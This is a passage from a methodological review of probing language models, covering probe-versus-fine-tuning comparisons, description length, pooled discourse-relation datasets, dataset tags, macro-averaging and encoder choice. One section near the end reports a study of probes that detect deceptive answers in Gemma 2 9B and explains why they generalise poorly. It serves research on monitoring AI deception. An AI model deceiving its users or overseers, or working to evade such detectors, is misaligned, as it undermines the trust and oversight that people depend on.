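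Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that description length is an inherently better measure. They point to a standard approximation in which the number of bits needed to describe a simple model depends only on its number of weights and the number of examples. Both numbers are the same whether the states come from a pretrained model or a random one, so any difference in codelength would come from how well the probe fits the labels. The online code does not rely on this approximation, but it is less sensitive on large datasets. In Voita and Titov's scheme, the last block holds half of all the labels, so the total mostly reflects how well a probe does once it has plenty of data. Their first block had about 950 labels, more than the smallest discourse dataset has in total. Publishing the whole learning curve along with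 the codelength avoids this problem.

### Comparing systems at equal label counts

The online code works for any system with a fixed training procedure, including a fine-tuned one. Voita and Titov cite Talmor and colleagues, who used learning curves to judge whether a language model's performance came from its pretrained representations or from fine-tuning.

To compare how much a probe and a reference system learn from labelled examples, a researcher draws training sets of increasing size, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples, with each set containing the one before. The researcher trains both systems on each set and evaluates them on the same test data. The reference system must restart from its pretrained weights each time. Labelled examples used to choose a layer, a learning rate or a stopping point also count towards a system's total, and both systems should have the same number.

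The scores of fine-tuned systems can change a great deal with the number of labelled examples. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on several tasks with different amounts of data. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, on three of these tasks.

| Task | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 7,000 examples | All examples |
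|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive or negative (67,000 examples) | 86.8 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (364,000) | 76.9 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (393,000) | 60.2 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 83.2 |

A hypothetical probe that scored 75% on the last task regardless of the number of examples would beat the fine-tuned system by 15 points with 1,000 examples, roughly match it with 7,000 and lose by 8 points with the full set. If a paper reported only one of these comparisons, its conclusion would depend on the number of examples used.

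The number of training steps can also distort the curve. Mehrafarin and colleagues trained for five passes over each training set, so the system with 1,000 examples received far fewer weight updates than the system with 393,000. Shorter training may explain some of its lower accuracy. Researchers can test this by training longer on the small sets.

Training-set size also affects the results when researchers probe a model to see what fine-tuning changed. Mehrafarin and colleagues probed BERT's last layer for whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. The probe scored 83.2% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all 364,000 question pairs lowered the score by 29.1 points, close to chance, while fine-tuning on only 7,000 of them lowered it by 5.7 points.

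A difference between two fine-tuned models can therefore look like an effect of the task when it comes from data size. Fine-tuning BERT on a full set of 8,500 examples to judge whether sentences are grammatical raised the probe's score by 6.2 points. The probe scored 35 points higher on this grammar model than on the question model when both had their full datasets. The difference was 12 points with 7,000 examples each, and 8 points with 1,000. Most of the original gap came from the amount of training, though the task clearly mattered too.

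In a further experiment, Mehrafarin and colleagues held the number of updates constant. A model that went through 7,000 question pairs many times had a probing score of 73.2%, compared with 73.3% for one that saw the full set once. They conclude that the number of updates matters more than the variety of the examples. Probing is therefore a poor way to compare models fine-tuned on very different amounts of data, and even equal amounts may not be enough if one model trained for much longer.

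### Floors trained on the same labels

A baseline that starts with little or no relevant knowledge and is trained on the same labels shows how well a system can do without that knowledge. If a probe on a copy of the model with random weights does nearly as well as one on the pretrained model, the labels and the words themselves account for most of the score.

With plenty of labels, a probe can easily learn the task from the examples themselves. Hewitt and Liang's flexible probe for parts of speech scored 97.3% on ELMo and 97.1% on a version with untrained layers. An earlier study by Zhang and Bowman found a similarly small gap, which widened when the probes had fewer training examples. Voita and Titov compared the first layer of ELMo with a random copy and found that codelength shows the difference without discarding data.

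| Property | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Codelength, trained (kilobits) | Codelength, random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

For parts of speech, the random copy's accuracy is only 2.1 points below ELMo's, but its codelength is 53% longer. The copy kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which helps explain its high scores. This makes it a baseline for what the layers above the word vectors learned, and a stricter one than a fully random network would be.

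The fine-tuned system also needs a baseline, which a researcher can get by training the same network from random weights on the same labels. The difference between the two scores measures how much pretraining contributed to the fine-tuned system's performance.

Flaws in the test data can also cause high scores on random copies. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets for edge probing, a family of tasks in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or a pair of them, using only their states. Many test items also appear in the training data. In one large part-of-speech dataset, a classifier could label 98.1% of the test words correctly by memorising the training examples.

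When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these words, linear probes scored 81.6% on the rest with pretrained BERT and 17.4% with a random copy. On the full test set, the scores had been about 96.5% and 62%, so the gap grew from 34 points to 64. Random copies lost more than pretrained models in 11 of the 17 datasets. But on a small dataset about what pronouns refer to, linear probes scored 48.4% with pretrained BERT and 49.7% with a random copy after the same filtering.

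Test items repeated from the training data can also hide a gap between a probe and a fine-tuned system, because both can memorise them. If both systems get 80% of the test items right by memorising, a difference of 20 points on the remaining items shrinks to 4 points overall. Reporting accuracy separately on unrepeated items solves this. The problem is probably smaller for discourse relations, since long spans rarely repeat, although a system can still guess the relation from a connective such as "because".

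Another kind of baseline uses the text without the language model. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for three things a user's request might require of an AI system with access to tools: outside information, processing such as arithmetic, and a change to something in the world, such as making a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about all three.

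Choo and colleagues trained linear probes and three text baselines on the same 1,600 requests. One baseline counts words and pairs of words, and another also counts short sequences of characters. The third uses sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate frozen network produces for whole sentences. On 920 test requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0%, while the baselines scored between 83.3% and 86.0% from the text alone.

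The researchers also used other language models to help write 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a live inventory, but the request itself contains the number. On these requests, the probe scored 60.5% and the baselines between 35.9% and 38.6%. When the wording was misleading about whether a request needed processing, the probe was right 67.1% of the time and the two word-based baselines 44.3%, which is worse than guessing.

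These results are good evidence that the model's states provide information beyond surface wording. The probe's own drop of more than 33 points suggests that it relied on wording to some extent too. The main experiments do not include a fine-tuned system, so they give a lower reference point for the probe but no upper one. A small network fine-tuned on the same 1,600 requests might score well below 94.0% or slightly above it, and the study does not show how it would perform on the misleading requests.

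Testing probes on a different kind of example from those they were trained on is another way to rule out shortcuts. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built pairs of sentences in which one or two mild words decide whether an action is moral, such as lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. A classifier that weighs individual words scored 63%, where chance is 50%. Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of its deciding words with the other three. The probes still worked, which a memorised list of words would not explain.

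### Information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a floor from a probe's score is a rough way to measure what the states add. Pimentel and colleagues define the gain of the states R over a baseline B as the difference in the information they carry about the labels:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; B) = H(T | B) − H(T | R)

One study compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a baseline that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty about a label is 3.61 bits before the word is seen. A fastText vector reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT's representation reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. For labelling grammatical relations between words, the largest gain in any of the 11 languages was 0.55 bits, about 12% of the total uncertainty.

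In six of the languages, BERT showed no gain for parts of speech, and in Turkish it did worse than fastText by 0.13 bits. BERT's state for a word in context also identifies the word, so it contains everything that the fastText vector does and should in theory allow predictions that are at least as good. But a probe has to learn to extract that information from a limited number of labels, and a negative gain means that the probe on BERT fell further short of the best possible predictions than the probe on fastText did.

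Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and other researchers proposed in 2021, avoids much of this problem by giving the probe both inputs. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the states:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe of a chosen type V, such as linear probes, can reach. The difference measures how much the model's states help a probe of that type when it already has the baseline.

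Suppose one probe reaches 80% accuracy using word counts and another reaches 80% using a model's states, but they make mistakes on different examples. A probe given both inputs might reach 90%. The states would then add 10 points to what word counts achieve alone, even though the difference between the two original accuracies is zero.

Conditional probing would be useful for the discourse probes, which receive attention scores but no words. With the words of the two spans as the baseline, it would show what the attention scores add. The baseline could also be the fine-tuned system's predictions. A probe that scores lower than the fine-tuned system may still correct some of its mistakes, and the combined score would show this. The researcher would have to train the combined probe on examples that the fine-tuned system had not seen in training, because the system's predictions are usually more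 accurate on its training examples than on new ones.

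## One model for all datasets or one for each

Pooled training gives a classifier more labelled examples, but from annotators who followed different rules. In Eichin and colleagues' study of discourse relations, pooling lowered the fine-tuned reference system's score by 17.8 points, while the best probe's score mostly did not fall. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the probes generalise across languages and the reference system does not. But pooling can lower a system's score without any loss of understanding, and it can lower one system's score more than another's.

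### Why pooling can lower accuracy

Suppose two datasets of equal size contain the same kind of text pair. Annotators labeled 80% of the pairs A and the rest B in dataset 1, and did the reverse in dataset 2. Nothing in the text shows which pairs are the exceptions, so a classifier can do no better than predict the more common label.

| Classifier | Prediction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
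| One for each dataset | A for dataset 1, B for dataset 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pooled, cannot tell the datasets apart | The same label every time, such as A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Pooled, with a dataset tag | A for dataset 1, B for dataset 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A dataset tag is an extra input that names the dataset an example comes from. Adding it restores the 30 points lost by pooling the datasets, but doesn't improve how the classifier interprets the text. A classifier given only the tag would also score 80%, so reaching that score doesn't require using the text at all. A system that uses tags therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that always predicts each dataset's most common label.

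A pooled classifier can also work out the dataset from the text. If it identifies the dataset correctly in a share q of cases (at least half) and predicts the label which that dataset favours, its accuracy is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

With q = 0.9, the classifier scores 74%. A pooled system with better clues about a text's source will score higher than one with worse clues, even if both are equally good at discourse.

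If dataset 1 is three times the size of dataset 2, label A makes up 65% of the pooled examples. The pooled classifier then always predicts A, so pooling reduces accuracy only on the smaller dataset.

Real annotators do disagree in this way. *DisCuT and DiscReT* (Pujol, Rousseau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a newspaper article that appears in two English datasets: "Call it a fad. Or call it the wave of the future." The RST annotators labelled the relation as a contrast, and the PDTB annotators labelled it as a choice between alternatives. Eichin and colleagues' mapping also puts these labels in different classes. Both datasets contain the same two spans from the same article, so a model needs a tag to determine which label is correct for the test and can't work it out from the wording or the rest of the document.

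### The same comparison for both systems

Eichin and colleagues trained probes on Aya-23-35B, each with data from a single language, and compared them with the pooled probe. Pooling raised accuracy by 6.9 points for Turkish, 2.0 for both Farsi and Chinese, 1.7 for French and 1.2 for Russian. It made no difference for Basque and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Thai.

A probe trained on one language may still be trained on several datasets, however. The English probe's datasets together follow all four theories of discourse, so it already had to fit conflicting annotation rules, unlike the dataset-specific reference. Chinese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish also have more than one dataset each.

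The other eight languages have one dataset each, so the two kinds of training are the same for them. The table shows how pooling changed accuracy, in percentage points, for three of these languages.

| Dataset | Aya-23-35B probe | Reference system |
|---|---|---|
| French | +1.7 | −29.6 |
| Basque | 0.0 | −26.4 |
| Thai | −3.2 | +6.3 |

The contrast between the systems is just as strong for French and Basque, but it is reversed for Thai, so the three rows do not support a general claim that pooling helps probes and hurts fine-tuned systems.

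The French and Basque results also make it unlikely that the reference did badly because it mixed up the datasets. Only one dataset is in French, so French words are enough to identify it. The pooled reference could have learned from them which annotators' rules applied, but it still lost almost 30 points.

### What dataset tags are worth

Researchers can test for confusion between datasets more generally by adding tags to a pooled system. The 2025 DISRPT competition produced several suitable systems. Each team had to use a single model of at most four billion parameters for all the datasets (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025, *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*). Winners of earlier editions had trained separate models for single datasets or for groups of them. The competition's shared labels differ somewhat from those of Eichin and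 colleagues. The organisers reran the five systems that classified relations and averaged their accuracy over 38 datasets.

| System | Pretrained network and training | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeDisCo | Qwen3-4B, fully fine-tuned | 71.2 |
| HITS | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned with the help of explanations from a 72-billion-parameter model | 67.8 |
| DiscReT | XLM-RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 64.3 |
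| CLaC | A multilingual network, fine-tuned through small added modules | 63.5 |
| SeCoRel | XLM-RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 60.1 |

The winner, DeDisCo, is a language model that receives a written instruction and outputs one of the 17 labels. As Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, the instruction includes the language, the dataset and the discourse theory the annotators followed. It also includes the direction of the relation, the surrounding sentences and a few features, such as whether the same person produced both spans. DeDisCo is based on Qwen3-4B, which has 4.02 billion parameters, slightly over the limit, so the researchers removed one layer. They then fine-tuned all remaining weights on the pooled data and some examples translated from English.

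In Ju and colleagues' own evaluation, DeDisCo had a macro-average of 71.28%. Removing the three tags for language, dataset and theory lowered it by 1.18 points, to 70.10%. Accuracy fell on 24 datasets and rose on 14.

Based on the worked example, tags should matter most when the language does not already identify the dataset, and the published scores fit this prediction. In the ten languages with only one dataset, removing the tags made almost no difference on average (a gain of 0.04 points). On the 28 datasets that share a language with another dataset, removing them lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points. Individual changes of a point or two may be due to chance, especially on the smaller test sets.

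The results on the two English datasets built on the same newspaper articles are also much like the example with unequal sizes. Without tags, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on the smaller dataset (RST) but by only 0.6 points on the larger one (PDTB). This would be expected if the untagged model tended to follow the larger dataset's rules.

Other studies also found small effects. Pujol and colleagues gained only 0.1 points by adding language and theory tags and direction marks to a pooled XLM-RoBERTa-base. Metheniti and colleagues gained 2.0 points with tags for language, dataset and theory.

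Chistova (2025), in *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser*, trained one system on 18 datasets at once, each with its own list of labels. The system divides a document into spans, builds an RST tree and labels the relations. For each dataset, Chistova blocked the labels that its annotators never used, so the system could not predict them. This raised the overall score from 41.8 to 42.3.

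All these gains are far smaller than the 17.8 points the reference lost. They measure only what a tag adds to the clues already in the text, but the pooled reference also had such clues.

### Does the document give the dataset away?

Unlike the reference, the probes can use the text before the spans. The subject and style of that text could reveal which dataset the document comes from, which would help a pooled probe apply that dataset's annotation rules.

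Context clearly helps a classifier, since removing the surrounding sentences from DeDisCo's instruction lowered its macro-average by 4.72 points. The instruction still named the dataset, so this loss must come mainly from missing information about the relation itself. The probes may have benefited from context in the same way, and that benefit would not depend on pooling.

Nobody has tested whether the dataset can be predicted from the attention scores in Eichin and colleagues' study. A simple test would be to train the same kind of probe on the same scores, with the dataset as the label instead of the relation. English would be the best language for this, since it has seven datasets. If the probe succeeded, the researchers could add dataset tags to both pooled systems. If the tags improved the reference but not the relation probe, that would suggest the relation probe was already using information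 about the dataset.

### Was the pooled reference badly trained?

Pooling does not hurt fine-tuned systems in general, since Pujol and colleagues found that it improved theirs. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base, the same encoder as in Eichin and colleagues' pooled reference, once on all the datasets in the competition's regular 2025 release and once on each of these datasets separately. The comparison leaves out six datasets that the organisers added late in the competition. On validation data, the pooled model averaged 62.4% and the separate models 55.1%, a gain of 7.4 points when calculated from the unrounded averages.

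Part of this gain may come from weak separate models. Every model went through its training data at most ten times, in batches of 16 examples. A dataset of 500 pairs therefore allowed only about 310 weight updates, which may be too few. (Eichin and colleagues gave their probes at least 10,000 updates, even on small datasets.)

Chistova's comparison is less open to this objection. The separate models trained until their validation scores stopped improving, and some used extra training examples cut from the original trees. All models used the same encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-large, and Chistova averaged three runs of each. The pooled model still beat the best separate model on 16 of the 18 datasets.

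| Dataset | Best separate model | Pooled model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 12.3 | 26.8 | +14.5 |
| Spanish (smaller dataset) | 27.3 | 40.8 | +13.5 |
| Basque | 22.7 | 35.3 | +12.6 |
| English (newspaper articles) | 52.9 | 53.5 | +0.6 |
| English (many genres) | 47.4 | 46.9 | −0.5 |
| Russian (many genres) | 46.0 | 44.1 | −1.9 |

The scores are F1 for the complete labelled tree, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs of spans, but the direction of change can. Basque gained 12.6 points from pooling here, while Eichin and colleagues' reference lost 26.4 points on Basque. Small datasets gained most, and the two that lost were large and already covered many genres.

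The pooled reference's 47.9% also looks low beside other pooled versions of the same encoder. SeCoRel scored 60.1% on the 2025 test data. Metheniti and colleagues' version with only the two spans as input scored 57.2%, even though it had to choose from 102 labels. The datasets and labels differ between these studies, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a well-trained pooled XLM-RoBERTa-base would probably have scored above 47.9%.

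The cause of the failure is unclear. Eichin and colleagues describe the training settings for their probes but not for the reference system. Its hand-crafted features may have suited some datasets and harmed others, or training may have stopped too early. The 17.8-point drop also includes the effect of changing the encoder. For Basque and French in particular, an encoder chosen for the language could account for much of the difference.

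This therefore provides little evidence that fine-tuned systems cannot generalise across languages. The probes may still generalise, but the reference's poor pooled score is not a good reason to think they do it better.

### Two systems and two ways of training

A fair test of pooling needs four scores, one for each of the two systems after pooled training and one for each after dataset-specific training. The language model, encoder, labels and test sets should stay the same throughout. Eichin and colleagues' study provides three of these scores, but its two versions of the reference system use different encoders.

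| | Pooled training | Dataset-specific training |
|---|---|---|
| **Aya-23-35B probe** | 58.2 | Not measured |
| **Reference system** | 47.9 | 65.7 |

Comparing scores within a row isolates the effect of pooling on one system, while comparing them within a column shows which system does better with the same training data. In the pooled column, the probe leads by 10.3 points. The other column has no such comparison. The pooled probe scores 7.5 points below the dataset-specific reference, but that gap mixes the effect of the system with the effect of pooling.

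Filling the empty cell would take only 22 new probes, one for each dataset that has training data. If the new probes averaged 52%, the probe would score about 14 points below the fine-tuned system when both were trained on one dataset at a time, and much of the probe's pooled score would depend on labels from other datasets. If they averaged 62%, the gap would be only about 4 points, and pooling would be hurting the probe too.

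The claim that probes gain more from pooling than fine-tuned systems do requires all four scores:

(pooled probe − specific probe) − (pooled reference − specific reference)

If pooling did not change the probe's score, the published reference scores would give the probe an advantage of 0 − (−17.8) = 17.8 points. With a reference that gained 7.4 points from pooling, as the models of Pujol and colleagues did, the probe would instead have a disadvantage of 7.4 points. The comparison could therefore favor either the probe or the fine-tuned system, depending on which fine-tuned system the researchers chose.

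### How the average weighs small datasets

Most of these figures are macro-averages. In Eichin and colleagues' study, the English TED talks (529 pairs) and the English newspaper articles (47,851 pairs) each have a weight of 1/26, or 3.8%, in the macro-average. If every pair counted equally, the talks would have a weight of about 0.2% and the newspaper articles about 21%, assuming the test sets were proportional in size to the full datasets.

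Which system scores higher can depend on the choice of average. Suppose a probe and a reference system have the following accuracies on a large and a small test set.

| Test set | Probe | Reference system |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs | 78% | 80% |
| 100 pairs | 60% | 50% |
| **Macro-average** | **69%** | **65%** |
| **Average over all pairs** | **77.8%** | **79.7%** |

The probe is ahead by four points in the macro-average, which weights datasets equally, and behind by about two in the average over pairs. Both averages are valid, but the first describes performance on a typical dataset and the second describes performance on a typical pair from this collection.

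In DeDisCo's results, removing the features taken from DisCoDisCo lowered the macro-average by 0.08 points but raised the average over all pairs by 0.25. Both changes are tiny, but someone who reported only one average would conclude that the features help or hurt depending on which one they chose. The choice of average also affects DeDisCo's headline score, which is 71.28% as a macro-average and 76.13% over all pairs.

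The macro-average tends to favour pooled training, because small datasets can gain the most from other datasets' examples. Training, however, normally gives every pair equal or nearly equal weight. Basque makes up 1.7% of the pairs in Eichin and colleagues' data but 3.8% of the macro-average. The researchers chose not to rebalance the training data by language, so Basque counted for less in a pooled system's training than in its final score. Publishing the accuracy on each dataset along with both averages lets readers see which datasets account for a system's lead.

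### Tests on unseen datasets

If a system has learned about discourse in general, and not just the habits of certain annotators, it should also work on datasets it was not trained on. Testing it on such datasets removes the advantage of recognising a dataset, since the system has never seen their labels.

Researchers who pool datasets have to make sure that the test text does not appear in the training data. Before the 2025 competition, Braud and colleagues found that some newspaper articles in the test set of one English dataset were in the training set of another, and they changed the split to prevent this. Eichin and colleagues used the 2023 data, so their pooled systems may have trained on some of the test articles, although with labels from a different project. Any benefit would have gone to the pooled systems, so this overlap cannot explain why the pooled reference did so badly.

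Eichin and colleagues' best evidence that probes generalise comes from a test of this kind. A probe trained only on English scored 45.3% on French, 48.2% on Portuguese and 49% on Spanish. The probe trained on French scored about 49% on French, so training on English instead lowered the score by less than four points, though the English probe had far more examples. This result does not depend on the reference. Showing that probes generalise better than fine-tuned systems would require training the reference on English alone and testing it on the same languages.

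Fine-tuned systems can struggle with new datasets. Pujol and colleagues tested a pooled XLM-RoBERTa-base on Polish and Nigerian Pidgin before it had seen any labelled examples in those languages. It scored 35.5% and 25.6%, respectively. Training that included the new datasets raised the scores to 53.2% and 50.6%. The test does not show how much of the increase came from learning the language and how much from learning the annotators' habits.

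Training on more datasets does not necessarily help a system handle unfamiliar genres. Chistova tested two systems on English texts from eight unusual genres, including poetry, medical notes and legal documents. One was trained on a single English dataset with the same annotation rules as these texts, and scored 38.6 for the complete tree. The other was trained on all 18 datasets and scored 39.4. This 0.8-point gain is far smaller than the pooled system's gains on familiar small datasets.

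Tags and features that help on familiar datasets can be useless or harmful on a new one. DeDisCo had no training examples from an English dataset about COVID-19, so the dataset's name was new to it. Removing the tags raised accuracy on this dataset from 68.2% to 70.5%, and removing the DisCoDisCo features raised it to 73.2%.

Probes can fail on new datasets just as badly, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They tried to detect deceptive answers from the internal states of the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained their baseline probe on about 200 short factual statements, which they inserted as the model's answers. Each statement appeared once with an instruction to act like an honest person and once with an instruction to act like a deceptive one. They then tested the probe on ten datasets of answers that the model had written itself, in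 situations such as speaking for a company with something to hide.

The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The baseline probe averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. When they instead trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

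Natarajan and colleagues attribute the baseline's uneven results to differences between kinds of deception. They also trained probes with instructions that described particular kinds, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average AUC to 0.797, still far below that of the dataset-specific probes.

The dataset-specific probes use the model's states to separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly within most of these datasets. They may not be detecting deception, because if the deceptive answers in a dataset also differ from the honest ones in subject or style, a probe can learn that difference and fail on other data. The states could still contain a general sign of deception despite the baseline's low average, since 200 inserted statements may be too narrow a training set to find it.

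Testing a probe on each of the ten datasets in turn, after training it on the other nine, would help to separate these explanations. A high score would be much better evidence of a general sign of deception than 0.993 on familiar datasets. A fine-tuned classifier trained and tested on the same splits would show whether the frozen states generalise better than a system that learns the task from the text.

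## Which encoder the reference system is built on

Eichin and colleagues probed Aya-23-35B but fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. Training both systems on the same labels and pooled data does not remove this difference. When a probe and a reference system start from different pretrained networks, part of the performance gap comes from the networks and would remain even if the researchers fine-tuned both.

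### Splitting the gap

Call the probed model A and the reference system's encoder B. Let P(A) be the probe's score, and let F(A) and F(B) be the scores of the two models after fine-tuning on the same labelled examples. Adding and subtracting F(A) splits the gap in two:

F(B) − P(A) = [F(B) − F(A)] + [F(A) − P(A)]

The first bracket compares two fine-tuned networks and does not involve the probe. The second compares model A after fine-tuning with model A frozen, so it is the only one that reflects the effect of freezing the model under study.

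To measure the second bracket, a researcher needs a same-model reference, made by fine-tuning the model that the probe reads. Griffiths and Musolesi had one for their small language models. Eichin and colleagues did not, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning their language models would probably give better results. If Aya-23-35B were to score 72% after fine-tuning on all the datasets, both published gaps would split as follows, in percentage points.

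| Reference system | Reference minus probe | Reference minus fine-tuned Aya | Fine-tuned Aya minus probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (47.9%) | −10.3 | −24.1 | 13.8 |
| Dataset-specific (65.7%) | 7.5 | −6.3 | 13.8 |

Freezing lowers the probe's score by 13.8 points in both comparisons. If fine-tuned Aya scored only 60%, freezing would lower the score by 1.8 points, but the published gaps would not change. The gaps therefore give no information about how much freezing lowers the score.

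### Cheaper ways to fine-tune the probed model

Fine-tuning all the weights of a 35-billion-parameter model takes a great deal of memory, because the training program has to store several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + UV

U has only r columns and V has only r rows, where r is the rank of the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

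*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) treats LoRA as a kind of probe because the original weights stay frozen. In this comparison, LoRA belongs with fine-tuning because its weight updates change the hidden states that the classifier reads.

LoRA often comes close to full fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) compared the two on RoBERTa-large, an English encoder from 2019, using 17 text classification datasets. With 512 or more labelled examples, the average scores of the two methods differed by at most 0.2 points on 11 of the datasets and by 0.6 points on the other six. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) reports that higher LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning did not necessarily improve on rank 8 when larger language models predicted people's answers to survey questions.

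The other method that takes little compute is partial unfreezing, in which the researcher trains the classifier and the top layers but keeps the pretrained weights in the lower layers.

### Three encoders, frozen and fine-tuned

Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim, in *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*, tested full fine-tuning and partial unfreezing on discourse relations. They trained multilingual BERT (mBERT) and two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa on about 170,000 pairs of spans pooled from the 2025 competition's datasets. The table gives each encoder's accuracy, in percent, on about 28,000 development pairs, by the number of layers trained.

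| Encoder | None (frozen) | Top 25% | Top 50% | Top 75% | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.4 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 33.3 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 32.2 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

Training only the top quarter of the layers recovers 95% to 99% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives over a frozen encoder. In XLM-RoBERTa-large, that quarter is six of the 24 layers and holds about 14% of the parameters. The scores to the right of the top-quarter column are too close to rank from a single run of each.

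Now suppose that a researcher probes mBERT and uses a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base as the reference. The gap is

65.4 − 53.4 = (65.4 − 64.4) + (64.4 − 53.4) = 1.0 + 11.0

If the researcher swaps the two encoders, it becomes

64.4 − 33.3 = (64.4 − 65.4) + (65.4 − 33.3) = −1.0 + 32.1

With the same two networks, data and labels, the gap is 12 or 31 points, depending on which network the researcher freezes. Freezing accounts for almost all of both gaps, and it lowers the score about three times as much for XLM-RoBERTa-base.

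mBERT trails XLM-RoBERTa-base by one point after full fine-tuning, but when both are frozen it leads by 20 points overall and is ahead in all 16 languages. The frozen scores alone would suggest that mBERT contains far more information about discourse. Frozen XLM-RoBERTa-base is only ten points better than a system that always answers "elaboration", the correct label for 23.3% of the development pairs.

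The effect of the encoder therefore depends on which scores the researcher uses to measure it. The researcher can also split the original 12-point gap using the frozen scores, as 32.1 − 20.1, which makes the difference between the encoders −20.1 points instead of +1.0. Both calculations are correct, but only the one that gives +1.0 isolates the loss from freezing mBERT, the model the researcher set out to study.

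Training only the top six layers of XLM-RoBERTa-large also shows that the frozen states at layer 18 contain enough information to classify 65.9% of the pairs correctly, since those six layers receive no other input. The frozen score of 32.2% is therefore not the limit of what the model's states can support. The information may still be hard to extract, because the six layers are far more powerful than an ordinary probe and start from pretrained weights.

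### Why the frozen XLM-RoBERTa scored so low

The readout is a likely cause. Turk and colleagues used the default classifiers of a standard software library, which take only the first token's final state. mBERT's pretraining prepares this state for classifying pairs of spans, because it included next-sentence prediction, which uses the first token's state to predict whether the second of two sentences followed the first. XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained only to fill in hidden words, which does not train the first token's state to summarize two spans. A classifier that takes only this state may therefore get little useful information, even if the states of the other tokens are informative.

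DisCoDisCo's best encoders fit this explanation, since they were trained on next-sentence prediction, unlike most RoBERTa-type models. They also came with a pretrained pooler, an extra layer through which the classifier reads the first token. Gessler and colleagues preferred XLM-RoBERTa-large for dividing German and French texts into spans, a task that uses the state of every token, but switched to BERT models for classifying relations in those two languages.

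Turk and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a low learning rate could also explain their results. They used a rate of 0.00003 for both the frozen encoders and the fully fine-tuned ones, which is usual for adjusting pretrained weights but low for training a new classifier from scratch. Slow training could hurt XLM-RoBERTa more than mBERT, because the library's default classifier for XLM-RoBERTa has an extra untrained layer where mBERT has its pretrained pooler. Repeating the frozen runs with an average over all tokens, and again with a higher learning rate, would separate the two causes.

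Older experiments make the readout explanation plausible. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) probed BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) with two readouts, the first token's state and the average over all tokens. On a task that tested whether the two halves of a sentence had been swapped, RoBERTa did much worse than the other two models with the first token but best of the three with the average. They attribute RoBERTa's poor first-token result to the lack of a sentence-level task in its pretraining.

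They also found that fine-tuning can seem to add knowledge when it mainly makes existing knowledge easier to read from the first token. After RoBERTa had learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, first-token probes on its upper layers got 5.4 points better at detecting swapped neighbouring words, while probes that used the average over all tokens gained only 1.7 points. In most cases, fine-tuning helped a first-token probe less than switching to the average would have.

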